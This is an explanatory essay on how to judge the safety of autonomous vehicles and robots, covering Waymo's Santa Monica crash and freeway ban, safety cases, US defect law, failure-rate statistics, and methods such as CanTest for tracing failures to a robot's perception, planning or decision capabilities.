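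Whether a system is negligent is a separate question from whether it reduces crashes overall. One manufacturer programmed its driving system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, and later recalled it. Koopman and Widen ask what would follow if a study found that this behaviour reduced rear-end collisions. The company would still have automated a traffic offence, and a pedestrian whom the system failed to detect at a stop sign could sue for negligence. Similarly, thirty years without an accident is no defence for a human driver who runs a red light.

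Koopman and Widen would therefore define safety as meeting a set of constraints. One could require a good average, while others could limit particular patterns of harm or forbid certain behaviour.

People who defend judging safety by the average have several replies. Koopman and Widen concede that constraints might reduce the technology's net benefit, and possibly even its net safety. In the imaginary city, a rule that blocked the new cars for endangering pedestrians would result in 20 fewer pedestrian deaths but 70 more deaths in vehicles. The proposed definition of risk also depends on how important a loss is to "stakeholders", but does not settle who counts as one or how to resolve disagreements among them, so an engineer cannot test a car against it. Finally, a count that separated pedestrians from passengers and included delays to ambulances would reveal some of the hidden harm.

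A better count of the people hurt can account for shifted risk but not negligence, because rolling through stop signs is objectionable regardless of how many people it hurts. Waymo also doesn't rely on the average alone. Kusano (2023) writes that the company's safety case aims to show an absence of unreasonable risk and covers expected driving behaviour beyond crash risk.

Much of the conflict comes from assuming that a regulator can only approve or forbid a whole fleet. In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but left them on city streets. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the department found the cars' repeated entry into construction zones to be "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three of them had driven into a closed section of Route 101 on 5 November.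 Waymo replied that the incident involved no collision or injury, and in earlier disputes it has cited a 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers. Waymo and the department could both be right, because the average bears on whether the fleet as a whole does more good than harm, while the department was judging one behaviour on one type of road. Waymo then suspended its freeway service nationwide. The service had operated in five metropolitan areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

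### Caution and the Santa Monica crash

Road users must obey specific rules and also take reasonable care. A breach of a specific rule is fairly easy to identify. Passing a school bus while its red lights flash is unsafe whether or not a child is crossing, and Waymo issued a recall for this behaviour in December 2025. Reasonable care depends on what a careful driver would have expected. California's basic speed law, for example, forbids driving faster than is prudent in the conditions, even below the posted limit.

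On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video from the car and the school. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. The limit at that point was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The girl reported minor injuries.

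Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) defended the car's performance by comparing it with that of a fully attentive human driver. The car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, the human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

NHTSA opened investigation PE26001 five days after the crash. According to the opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. It also plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, whether they keep to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

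Waymo's comparison does not measure caution, at least if the company used the model it has published for such purposes. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes this model as a sober driver whose eyes are always on the danger, a standard no real driver meets. The paper distinguishes conflict avoidance, such as slowing down where parked cars block the view, from collision avoidance, which is emergency braking or steering once a conflict has begun. The model tests only collision avoidance. The simulated human takes over at the speed the Waymo car had already chosen, so any lack of caution in the approach affects both equally.

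In a study of 16 simulated conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Arizona, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and the model driver prevented 10. This supports the claim that the system reacts well, but the researchers deliberately excluded the choice of approach speed from the comparison.

A rough calculation from Waymo's figures shows how much approach speed can matter. When a car brakes steadily, the square of its speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces the square by 253 (289 − 36). A car that approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped just short of the girl, since 15² is 225. The model driver, slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph, reduced the square by 93. Approaching at 10 mph, the same driver would have hit her at less than 3 mph, if at all, a gentler impact than the actual one despite the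 slower reaction.

The calculation leaves out the girl's own movement, and Waymo's speeds are approximate. It also cannot show that 17 mph was careless. A better benchmark for caution would be the speed at which careful drivers pass a line of cars outside a school in the morning. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March 2026. That November, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) mentioned NHTSA's investigation but reported no outcome.

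### Claims in the safety case

A safety case gives investigators something more definite to test than "appropriate caution" because its claims specify in advance how the system should behave. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, chosen to show whether one of those claims is false. Koopman and Widen explain that UL 4600 requires developers to use these indicators and field reports after launch because developers cannot expect to have found every hazard beforehand.

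Suppose a company claims in its safety case that its delivery robot comes within half a metre of a pedestrian on no more than 1 in 10,000 passes. In its first month the robot passes people 10,000 times and comes that close five times. If the claim were true, the company should expect about one such event, and five or more would occur in only about 0.4 per cent of months. The company should therefore treat the claim as false, even though the robot has not touched anyone. Any broader claim that depends on it, such as that the robot can share a pavement safely, is also less well supported.

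The same method would work for the street in Santa Monica. Waymo could claim that its cars pass stopped traffic near schools slowly enough to stop for a child who steps out. It could then record the speed of every such pass, which would give it many readings even if no child were hit.

An agent that contradicts its safety case is not necessarily dangerous. The threshold may have been stricter than necessary, but the developer should then justify a new one openly instead of quietly relaxing the old one. The test also favours companies that promise little. Under UL 4600, whoever writes a safety case decides what "safe" means, so a vague case may be consistent with almost any behaviour, and regulators still need the other tests.

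### What US law calls a defect

Federal law does not mention capability deficiencies. Section 30102 of Title 49 of the US Code defines "defect" to include any defect in performance, construction, a component or material. The definition is circular, but the word "performance" makes it broad. The same section defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents and of death or injury in an accident. To order a recall, NHTSA must show that a defect exists and that it relates to safety.

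The federal appeals court in Washington decided the leading cases, all of which involved General Motors. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), about truck wheels that broke under heavy loads, the court held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a "significant number of failures" in normal operation, which includes foreseeable abuse by owners. The number need only be more than trivial, and its significance depends on the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and the part's importance to safety. The court also held that the government can prove a defect from the performance record alone, without identifying an engineering cause, so by that reasoning a car with no broken part can still be defective.

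In 1977, a court took a common-sense view and found that a sudden loss of steering in old Cadillacs was an unreasonable risk, even though the steering part failed mostly at low speed and few people were injured. In 1988, however, the government lost a case about brakes that it said locked the rear wheels too early. Drivers' reports of skidding did not prove a defect, because any car can skid. Makers of driverless cars could similarly argue that any driver can hit a child who runs out from behind an SUV. Unlike a broken wheel, such a crash is not obviously a failure of the car, so the government would have to show that the software handled the situation worse than it should have.

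One event is enough to open an investigation. The summary of PE26001 lists one incident, one injury and an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same driving system. One event may not be enough to establish a defect, since the 1975 test refers to a number of failures, and Koopman and Widen observe that NHTSA usually looks for a pattern of losses.

The courts developed that test for parts that break one at a time, whereas every car in a driverless fleet runs the same software. Engineers can replay one crash in simulation and estimate how often other cars would repeat it. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, made a similar estimate in 2023 after one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her while pulling over. Cruise recalled 950 cars and estimated that a similar collision might recur once in every 10 million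 to 100 million miles. Because the company acted voluntarily, no court tested its reasoning, and none of the General Motors cases settles the point. The strongest legal argument based on a single event would include evidence that the software would do the same thing again.

### How many clean trials are enough

When an agent has not yet failed, its developer still has to estimate how often it might. Suppose the agent fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest value of *p* that remains plausible at the 95 per cent level, set this chance to 5 per cent:

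(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After n trials without a failure, a developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Claiming a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,750 with one. A robot that completes a demonstration 20 times without a mistake could still fail 14 per cent of the time.

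Independence is the hardest condition to satisfy. If a robot always fails in kitchens with a glass table, a developer who runs 3,000 trials in ten kitchens has only ten independent chances to find that failure. Even if the robot never fails in those ten, it could still fail in as many as a quarter of all kitchens. Software updates raise a similar problem, since trials of the old version count towards the new one only if the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

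The bound also helps in interpreting claims about real fleets. In early 2026 Waymo listed its rate of crashes with serious injuries in Los Angeles and Austin as 100 per cent below its human benchmark, meaning that it had recorded none. The strength of that evidence depends on how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. If they would have had three, Waymo's zero is barely enough to rule out that its fleet is as dangerous as human drivers. If they would have had 30, the fleet's rate is probably no more than a tenth of theirs.

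Deaths are rarer still, at slightly more than one per 100 million miles on US roads. A fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to support a claim that it had reached one per 100 million. Fifty million miles without a death would still be consistent with a rate six times higher. In the meantime, simulations and injury data can support the claim, but they rely on assumptions about which situations will arise and how injuries relate to deaths.

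### Per mile or per encounter

Failures per mile is a suitable measure for comparing total harm, but it can hide a dangerous deficiency. This rate is the number of encounters with the triggering condition per mile, multiplied by the probability that the agent fails in each one. If encounters are rare enough, the rate will be tiny however badly the agent handles them.

In an invented example, a fleet has trouble with children who step out from between stopped cars. The company then adds a freeway service, where this situation never arises.

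| | City service only | With freeway service |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 10 million | 20 million |
| Encounters with an emerging child | 50 | 50 |
| Failures | 5 | 5 |
| Failures per million miles | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Failures per encounter | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

A company's rate of failures to notice children, measured per mile, can halve because its cars do a smaller share of their driving near schools, even though they are no better at noticing children. If the company sent more cars past schools instead, the rate would rise with no change in the software. An insurer estimating next year's claims needs the rate per mile, but a developer deciding whether to repair the software, or a parent outside a school, needs the rate per encounter with a child.

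Rare encounters also limit how much a clean record can prove. If all 50 encounters had gone well, the company could report 10 million miles without a failure of this kind, but by the 3/*n* bound, the cars' failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent of encounters. Staged tests on a closed track can add encounters much faster than ordinary driving, provided the staged child behaves enough like a real one.

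An investigator who defines an encounter after an accident can produce almost any failure rate. In Santa Monica, "a child runs from behind an SUV beside a queue of five vehicles at 8:30 on a Friday" might describe one encounter and one failure, a rate of 100 per cent, while "a pedestrian near the road" might describe millions of encounters. The definition should include the conditions that plausibly affect the agent, such as a blocked view and a short time to react, and the investigator should settle on it before counting. A human benchmark has to use the same definition. Data on human encounters are much harder to obtain than crash rates per mile, because police reports do not record the encounters in which a driver slowed down and nothing happened.

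### How reliable robots are at concrete tasks

Robots that don't drive on roads have no equivalent of the long record of human driving. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, compiles the available evidence on robot tasks in factories, warehouses, homes and public places. It covers reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning whether a robot can do the task with new objects or in new places. Much of the evidence comes from the companies that make the robots.

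| Task | Reported reliability | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing varied warehouse goods | Over 99%, possibly 99.9%, according to roboticists | In commercial use |
| Delivering food | No overall figure; wheeled robots occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the road | Pilot |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | 95%, in a one-hour demonstration | Validated in the lab |
| Folding laundry | 99.4% for napkins, 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | Validated in the lab |
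| Inserting small objects | 83% for threading shoelaces; about 52% on average for a set of tasks that included using a key | Significant limits in the lab |
| Cooking simple meals | Unclear for most systems | Early research |

These success rates don't measure the harm done by the remaining failures, which varies greatly by task. The napkin robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4 per cent success rate, so it made about five bad folds, which hurt nobody. Amazon's picking robot, Vulcan, works in an area without people and calls for human help when it cannot handle an item, so much of its safety comes from the warehouse around it. A delivery robot may succeed on nearly every trip, but stopping once in the middle of a road is more serious than delivering many meals late.

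The same success rate can be intolerable in a home. Suppose a kitchen robot carries a hot pan three times a day and drops it once in 1,000 trips. Its 99.9 per cent reliability would match the upper end of roboticists' estimates for warehouse picking, but each household would still see about one dropped pan a year. Across 10,000 households, that is about 30 a day. Judging whether human cooks do better would require a count of how often people drop pans. Rivière and Denain compare robots with human workers mostly on speed, with robots typically 3 to 10 times slower, and do not cover injuries.

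Rivière and Denain identify transfer to new settings as the main bottleneck. The company Physical Intelligence has shown robots folding laundry and tidying bedrooms in homes they had not seen in training, but developers have hardly tested transfer for most of the other household tasks. Developers usually adapt a robot to a particular task and setting before they demonstrate it, and Rivière and Denain advise against assuming it will work elsewhere. Even 3,000 trials without a failure in the demonstration kitchen would therefore be weak evidence about a customer's kitchen, where the pans, lighting and people are different.

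## Tracing a failure to one capability

Developers who know only that a home robot fails on one trip in twenty can't tell whether to work on its vision, memory or route planning. Chen and colleagues built a testing method called CanTest to find out. They divide the robot's work into four capabilities: perception, memory, planning and decision. CanTest sends a simulated robot on errands, compares each capability's output with a correct version, and repeats each failed trip with a single output corrected. If the corrected trip succeeds, the developers have found an error that contributed to the failure.

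### Writing instructions that make the robot fail

CanTest takes its environments from HM3D, a dataset of 216 scanned indoor scenes with labeled rooms and objects. A large language model receives a room and an object and writes an instruction of one or two sentences, such as "Walk to the mirror in the bathroom." The instruction may not include coordinates, compass directions, or vague goals such as looking around.

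CanTest scores each instruction by whether the robot failed and how large the error behind the failure was. It then makes a new test by changing an old instruction, favouring those with high scores. Software testers call this kind of search fuzzing. A high-scoring instruction usually gets a mild change, to another object in the same room, because a similar trip will probably fail too. A low-scoring one usually gets an aggressive change, to a different room. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the original instruction sends the robot to the bedroom door, the mild change to the bedside table, and the aggressive change to a dining table in the lobby.

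### An oracle for each capability

In testing, an oracle is a source of the correct output. CanTest has an oracle for each capability. A navigation program and an image model supply most of the correct outputs. The navigation program has the full map of the home and computes a near-optimal route. The image model labels and outlines the objects in the robot's current view.

| Capability | Correct output | Error at step *t* |
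|---|---|---|
| Perception | The image model's labels and outlines | (1/*N*) Σ (label distance − box overlap), summed over *N* objects |
| Memory | A record of what was visible at each earlier step | 1 − similarity between the robot's memory and the record |
| Planning | The navigation program's route from step *t* onwards | 1 − nDTW(robot's route, expert's route) |
| Decision | The next action in the robot's own previous plan | 1 − match between the chosen and the planned action |

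Box overlap is the area that the robot's outline of an object shares with the expert's, divided by the total area the two outlines cover. A language model supplies the label distance, which is 0 for "sofa" and "couch", 0.6 for "cabinet" and "refrigerator", and 0.9 for "bed" and "microwave". An object with the right label and a perfect outline therefore scores −1, and one with an unrelated label in the wrong place scores close to 1. The language model also grades memory, with instructions to penalise invented rooms and objects but not omitted minor details. The planning score, nDTW (normalised dynamic time warping), measures how closely two paths agree in position and order.

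The paper does not state how large a value has to be to count as an error, or whether *N* includes objects that the robot missed entirely. If *N* covers only the robot's own detections, a missed mirror would not raise the perception error, even though Chen and colleagues give a missed mirror as their example of a perception failure.

### Replacing one output at a time

To find the errors that affected the result, CanTest takes each error in a failed trip and keeps everything before that step as it was. It substitutes the oracle's output for the robot's and lets the robot carry on from there. For an error by capability *C* at step *t*:

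δ(*C*, *t*) = 1 if the original trip failed and the trip with that output replaced succeeds; otherwise δ(*C*, *t*) = 0

Chen and colleagues call an error with δ = 1 "failure-inducing". If a trip contains several, they blame the earliest.

Suppose a robot has 30 steps to get from the kitchen, across the living room and through a green door to a bed. The direct route takes 18. At step 3 the robot labels an armchair as a sofa. At step 5 it mistakes the green door for a cupboard and wanders to the far end of the living room. At step 14 it recognises the door and could reach the bed in 10 more steps, but it plans a route of 20.

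| Output replaced | Steps needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | Failure |
| Perception at step 3 (armchair) | 34 | Failure |
| Perception at step 5 (green door) | 18 | Success |
| Planning at step 14 (route) | 24 | Success |

The missed door and the bad route are both failure-inducing, so the earliest-error rule assigns the failure to perception. This makes sense here, because a robot that recognises the door at step 5 never has to plan a route back. But the planner is still poor, and if the developers improve only perception, the robot will take the same kind of detour the next time it has to double back for another reason. A report on this failure should therefore list both errors.

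The rule also needs a way to break ties, which the paper does not give. If perception and planning both first go wrong at step 5, for example, the rule does not identify a single capability.

Once CanTest has blamed a capability, it uses the result to steer the search for new instructions. It scales the size of the blamed error to between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by a weight before adding it to the instruction's score:

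λ = average number of failures per capability ÷ number of failures blamed on this capability

In tests of an agent called ApexNav, CanTest attributed 72.2 failures to perception and 52.5 to planning, while the average across the four capabilities was 62.6. The totals are fractional, probably because they are averages over repeated runs. They give weights of about 0.87 for perception and 1.19 for planning, so an instruction that exposes a planning failure gets a larger boost and CanTest is more likely to reuse it.

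### Results on three navigation agents

Chen and colleagues tested ApexNav and two other recent navigation agents, MGDM and Mem2Ego, in Habitat 3, a simulator of indoor scenes. They compared CanTest with three other ways of generating tests. The first writes instructions at random. The second, BehAVExplor, comes from research on driving systems and searches for diverse behaviour. The third, VLATest, was the best of these three. It was designed for robots that handle objects, and it varies the target, distracting objects, lighting and camera angle. The team adapted it to navigation.

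| Agent | Failures found by CanTest | Failures found by VLATest | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ApexNav | 250.5 | 203.1 | 23.34% |
| MGDM | 244.8 | 198.3 | 23.45% |
| Mem2Ego | 233.7 | 174.8 | 33.70% |

CanTest also found more varied failures than the best baseline. The team sorted 100 ApexNav failures from each into eight types by hand. Those from CanTest covered all eight types, but those from the baseline included no robot that went in circles or confused the order in which it had passed landmarks.

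These totals measure how quickly a search finds failures, not how often the agents fail, because CanTest returns to instructions like those that have already caused failures. They also don't reliably show which capability is weakest, because the weighting evens out the counts. In ApexNav, CanTest found more perception failures than any other kind, but with random instructions, decision failures were the most common (24.8, against 20.4 for perception). A developer deciding what to repair first should give more weight to the random sample, provided its instructions resemble what customers ask for.

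To check the oracles, the team replaced the blamed capability's output with the correct output in each failed trip and counted how many trips then succeeded. These repair rates ranged from 81.30 per cent for ApexNav's memory to 96.69 per cent for Mem2Ego's decisions. They cover only trips on which the agents had already failed, so a developer who changes the agent itself still has to test it on new trips.

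### When no single correction is enough

The method assumes that exactly one capability is responsible for each failure, and Chen and colleagues include this assumption in their formal statement of the problem. The assumption fails if the invented example is changed slightly. Suppose the robot again mistakes the green door for a cupboard and loses 14 steps before it recognises the door. After going through, it plans a needlessly long route to the bed and loses another 14 steps. The direct route still takes 18 steps and the limit is still 30.

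| Output replaced | Steps needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | Failure |
| Perception only | 32 | Failure |
| Planning only | 32 | Failure |
| Perception and planning | 18 | Success |

Replacing only one error does not make the trip succeed, so under the formula neither error is failure-inducing and there is no earliest one to blame. Yet both errors contributed, since the trip succeeds when both are replaced. An investigator who tried only single replacements might conclude that the capabilities were sound and the step limit was too low.

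The paper does not explain what CanTest does with such a trip. The failures attributed to each capability add up exactly to the totals behind the published improvements, so every failure in those totals is attributed to one capability. It would be surprising if none of the 729 failures had a joint cause. CanTest may have left such failures out of the count or attributed them in a way the paper does not describe.

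Chen and colleagues never test joint replacements, though a simulator makes them practical. For a trip with 20 errors, testers would have 190 pairs to try in addition to the 20 single replacements. The first correction, however, changes everything after it. If the robot recognises the green door at once, it plans its route through the bedroom 14 steps earlier, so the second error no longer occurs at its old step. The testers would therefore have to let the oracle take over planning for the rest of the trip. If the trip succeeds with both corrections but not with either one alone, the report should name both capabilities.

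The same difficulty can arise when a single capability keeps making errors. CanTest replaces the output at one step, but a robot that fails to recognise a mirror at step 10 may well fail again at step 11. In the Tempe crash, correcting one label would probably have achieved little, because the label kept changing. A replacement test could correct perception throughout the car's approach, in line with Czarnecki and Kuwajima's error patterns.

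### What the expert knows and the robot does not

The navigation expert has a map that the robot lacks, which can lead the method to attribute failures to planning unfairly. Suppose the robot stands in a hallway with two closed doors and has to find a sofa in the lounge. Nothing it has seen shows which door leads there. It tries the left-hand door, searches the rooms beyond it and runs out of steps. The expert's route goes through the right-hand door, so the robot succeeds when given the expert's plan, and CanTest attributes the failure to planning. But no planner with the robot's information could have done better than guess. A fairer oracle would compute the best route from what the robot had seen so far.

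The decision oracle has a different weakness. It checks only whether the robot did what it had planned to do, so a robot that follows a bad plan has a decision error of zero. It can also count a good decision as an error. Suppose a cat walks in front of the robot, which turns aside instead of carrying on as planned and runs out of steps before reaching its destination. Restoring the planned action would send the robot straight at the cat but get it to its destination in time. CanTest would then attribute the failure to the decision capability, even though turning aside was the cautious choice.

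This can happen because Chen and colleagues' test of success ignores safety. Tracing capability deficiencies with this method requires a test that also counts unsafe behaviour as failure.

The team has run CanTest only in simulation, where a tester can restore the scene at step 14 exactly and let the robot continue, which nobody can do in a real home. For settings without a ready-made expert, Chen and colleagues suggest computing shortest paths on partly known maps and asking people to label scenes. For physical robots, they propose having people check important objects and waypoints, and training oracles on real logs. They have not yet tried these ideas. CanTest also requires readable output from each capability, which an agent built as a single end-to-end network may not provide.

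### Two discrepancies in the paper

According to the paper's appendix, CanTest attributes a failure to a capability only if replacing that capability's output has already turned the failure into a success. Repeating the replacement should then repair every trip, but it repaired about 639 of the 729, or 88 per cent, and the paper does not explain why.

Chen and colleagues say repair rates are lower for perception, memory and planning because errors in these capabilities can spread and impair later decisions. That could explain why correcting perception doesn't prevent a trip from failing, but by their own rule such a trip should not have counted as a perception failure. The main text and appendices don't resolve this inconsistency. The repair test may have replaced different outputs than the attribution test did, or the agents may behave differently each time they run.

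Random variation would be the more serious problem, because it would also cause harmless errors to be blamed. Suppose a failed trip has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding if the robot tries again with nothing corrected. If CanTest tests ten harmless errors on that trip, with one rerun for each, the chance that at least one rerun succeeds by luck is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The error tested in that rerun would then appear to have caused the failure. The obvious safeguard is to rerun each failed trip several times without any correction, but the paper reports no such reruns.

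The other discrepancy is in the score that guides the search, which adds a failure part to the weighted capability error. CanTest is supposed to favour instructions that cause failures, but the paper sets the failure part to 0 for a failure and 1 for a success, which rewards success. The algorithm in the appendix instead gives every successful trip a total score of 0.

A misprint most likely swapped the two values. Chen and colleagues report that CanTest still worked reasonably well with the failure part alone, which would be impossible if every instruction scored 0. They do not mention the conflict in the appendices, so anyone reproducing the results should check the team's code.

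### Collisions and the last half-second

Much of CanTest's design comes from *MoDitector*, a tool for testing driving systems. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used it to test Pylot, an open-source system with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, in the CARLA driving simulator. They attribute a collision to a module if it made an error in the last half-second before impact and no other module did. This rule can be applied after a single run, without replay.

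Their oracles allow for errors earlier in the chain. If perception places a car half a metre too far left, the prediction oracle shifts the car's true path by the same amount before comparing it with the predicted one. The planning oracle checks whether the planned path would hit any object at the positions the other modules predicted, and the control oracle compares the car's movement with the plan. CanTest's planning oracle doesn't allow for earlier errors, so a perception error that misleads the planner may also produce a high planning error.

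In three-hour runs on four driving scenarios, MoDitector found an average of 216.7 collisions that met its rule, compared with 79.0 for the best of three other methods. But in a preliminary study with two existing test generators, the rule excluded 237 of 363 collisions, typically because several modules had made errors.

Some of these errors may have been harmless, so fewer than two thirds of collisions may have joint causes. When Wang and colleagues added random noise to the output of one module at a time in runs that had gone well, even the strongest noise caused failures in only 19 per cent of runs for perception, 31 per cent for planning and 45 per cent for prediction. They accept that correcting one module might have prevented some of the excluded collisions, and leave collisions caused by several modules to future work. Because the tool excludes most collisions, it cannot be used to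 measure how often modules fail together.

The half-second window is also short. An investigator who looked only at the final half-second before the Tempe crash would have missed the changing labels and probably blamed whichever module was delaying braking. Even with a longer window, MoDitector's perception oracle could not have detected the changes, because it compares the outlines of objects and ignores their labels.

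Wang and colleagues checked MoDitector's attributions by rerunning each collision with corrected output from the module identified as the cause. This prevented 89.2 per cent of the collisions attributed to perception, 89.3 per cent of those attributed to prediction, and all of those attributed to planning or control. They say some perception and prediction collisions remained because later modules can still make unsafe choices when they receive correct information. This explanation works for MoDitector but not for CanTest, because MoDitector attributes a collision to a module without first trying a replacement.

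The perfect scores for planning and control are weaker evidence than they look. Too many plans are acceptable to define one correct answer, so the team used immediate braking as the "correct" output for both modules. But braking can prevent a collision whichever module caused it. To show that planning was at fault, a tester would need to substitute an ordinary good plan and check that braking does not prevent just as many of the collisions blamed on other modules.

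### Finding the error from a log alone

After a real accident, investigators may have only a log and no way to replay what happened. The best measurements of how well blame can be assigned from a log come from software agents. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which several language-model agents share a task, such as finding an answer on the web. They collected 184 failure logs in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the agent responsible and the decisive step in each log. They were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. In many logs several agents had made mistakes, and choosing the most serious was partly subjective.

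CanTest's definitions closely follow this study, which also attributes a failure to the earliest decisive error. The one important difference is that CanTest lets the robot continue by itself after a correction, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume that all later actions are correct too. Their assumption avoids the problem of joint causes. In the trip with two 14-step detours, correcting the missed door would be enough, because their definition assumes a good route afterwards. But taken literally, the definition also makes harmless mistakes decisive. If everything after the mislabelled armchair goes well, the trip succeeds, so the mislabelling becomes the earliest decisive error. In practice, the experts relied on their own judgement and did not replay anything.

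Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the responsible agent and step. The models named the agent correctly 53.5 per cent of the time with the best method, which gave them the whole log at once. For the step, the best method was to show the log one step at a time, which was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. Across the 58 logs from a hand-crafted system, though, all three methods correctly identified the agent that was most often responsible.

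Accuracy has since improved. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model turns the log into a graph whose arrows show where a later action reused earlier work. A second model starts from a suspect action and follows the arrows backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier action only if it can confirm from the log that the error came from there. The table gives results for models that did not see the correct answer to the task. Results before the slash are for logs from automatically generated systems, and those after it are for logs from the hand-crafted system.

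| Method | Correct agent (%) | Correct step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 / 12.0 | 19.1 / 4.2 |
| Whole log at once, GPT-4o | 51.1 / 53.4 | 13.5 / 3.5 |
| One step at a time, GPT-4o | 26.0 / 32.8 | 15.3 / 8.8 |
| Whole log at once, Opus 5 | 67.2 / 50.0 | 46.4 / 22.4 |
| Influence graph, Opus 5 | 71.2 / 63.8 | 55.2 / 29.3 |

On the generated systems, most of the improvement in finding the step came from the newer model. Opus 5 found the exact step in 46.4 per cent of cases from the plain log alone, and the graph added about 9 points. The graph method came within three steps of the right answer in 84 per cent of these logs, which is less impressive than it sounds because none has more than ten steps. On the hand-crafted system, where logs have up to 130 steps, the graph method found the exact step in fewer than a third of cases, no better than two earlier methods.

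Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is much easier than finding the error. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the responsible agent in 59.77 per cent of the hand-crafted system's logs but the step where the error occurred in only 6.90 per cent. It often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. A robot developer should be similarly wary of a diagnosis of "perception" that does not identify which object the robot misread and when.

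A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, uses experiments instead of expert judgement to establish what caused each failure. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls attribution nearly saturated on the dataset's single-agent runs, meaning that methods now get almost all of them right.

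However, the makers planted one error in each run and kept it only if it was enough to cause a failure, so the dataset is bound to contain few failures that need two errors. Even so, *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of its runs have more than one acceptable answer. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), many datasets assume one clear root cause, while several recent studies argue that asking for a single step often makes no sense. The same paper recommends reporting how much a method improves on guesses based only on where in the log errors usually occur. A high score on Who&When Pro shows that a method can find a single planted error, but it is weak evidence that the method can explain a failure like the trip with two detours, where neither correction is enough alone.

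## Diagnosing agents that have no separate modules

CanTest needs a readable output from each capability, which a vision-language-action model may not provide. If it doesn't, a tester has no plan to inspect or to replace with a better one.

Such an agent therefore has a planning deficiency if it fails more often when a task demands more planning and everything else stays the same. Suppose a kitchen robot sets a hot pan down on a plastic chopping board. It may have taken the board for wood, it may not have learned that plastic melts, or it may always use the nearest flat surface. A single run is consistent with all three explanations. If the robot chooses another surface once someone adds "plastic melts" to the instruction, it probably recognised the plastic but didn't know that it melts. If the added words make no difference, the cause may be perception or habit, or the robot may be ignoring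 its instructions.

Developers can look for such patterns by testing single skills and by changing the scene or instruction in controlled ways. They can also examine signals inside the network and, for some agents, the reasoning the agent writes out.

### Tests of single skills

Embodied Agent Interface, an earlier benchmark from 2024, tried to score the parts of a decision separately. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BEAR*, describe it as dividing decision-making into functions such as goal interpretation (working out what the user wants) and subgoal decomposition (breaking the goal into steps). Such scores show at which stage an answer went wrong, but Qi and colleagues, who are promoting a rival benchmark, object that the scores don't show which ability to improve. A model that lists the wrong steps for washing a cup may have reasoned badly or misunderstood where the cup was.

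BEAR tests narrower abilities. Its 4,469 questions combine images, video and text, and cover 14 skills in five categories. The team derived the categories from datasets of household activities. The examples below are adapted from its poster, *Dissecting Embodied Abilities in Multimodal Language Models*.

| Category | Skills | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing | Finding a whole object, an object described by its position, or part of an object | Point to the handle of the bike |
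| Bounding boxes | The same three, with a box instead of a point | Draw a box around the leftmost cup |
| Trajectory reasoning | Predicting the path of a gripper, a human hand or an object | Which arrow leads the gripper to the spoon? |
| Spatial reasoning | Locating objects, planning paths, judging relative direction | Where is the guitar from where I am now? |
| Task planning | Following the progress of a task, predicting the next action | What happens right after someone turns on the tap? |

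A sixth category combines these skills in 35 simulated episodes, such as putting an apple in a sink. The model passes an episode only if it answers every step correctly.

Qi and colleagues tested 20 multimodal language models, the kind developers use to build vision-language-action models. Most scored between 20 and 40 per cent. GPT-5 scored highest, at 52 per cent, while five human volunteers scored 89 per cent on a smaller set. GPT-5 pointed correctly to whole objects 70 per cent of the time, but to parts of objects only 55 per cent. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, so the scores now matter less than how the team diagnosed the errors.

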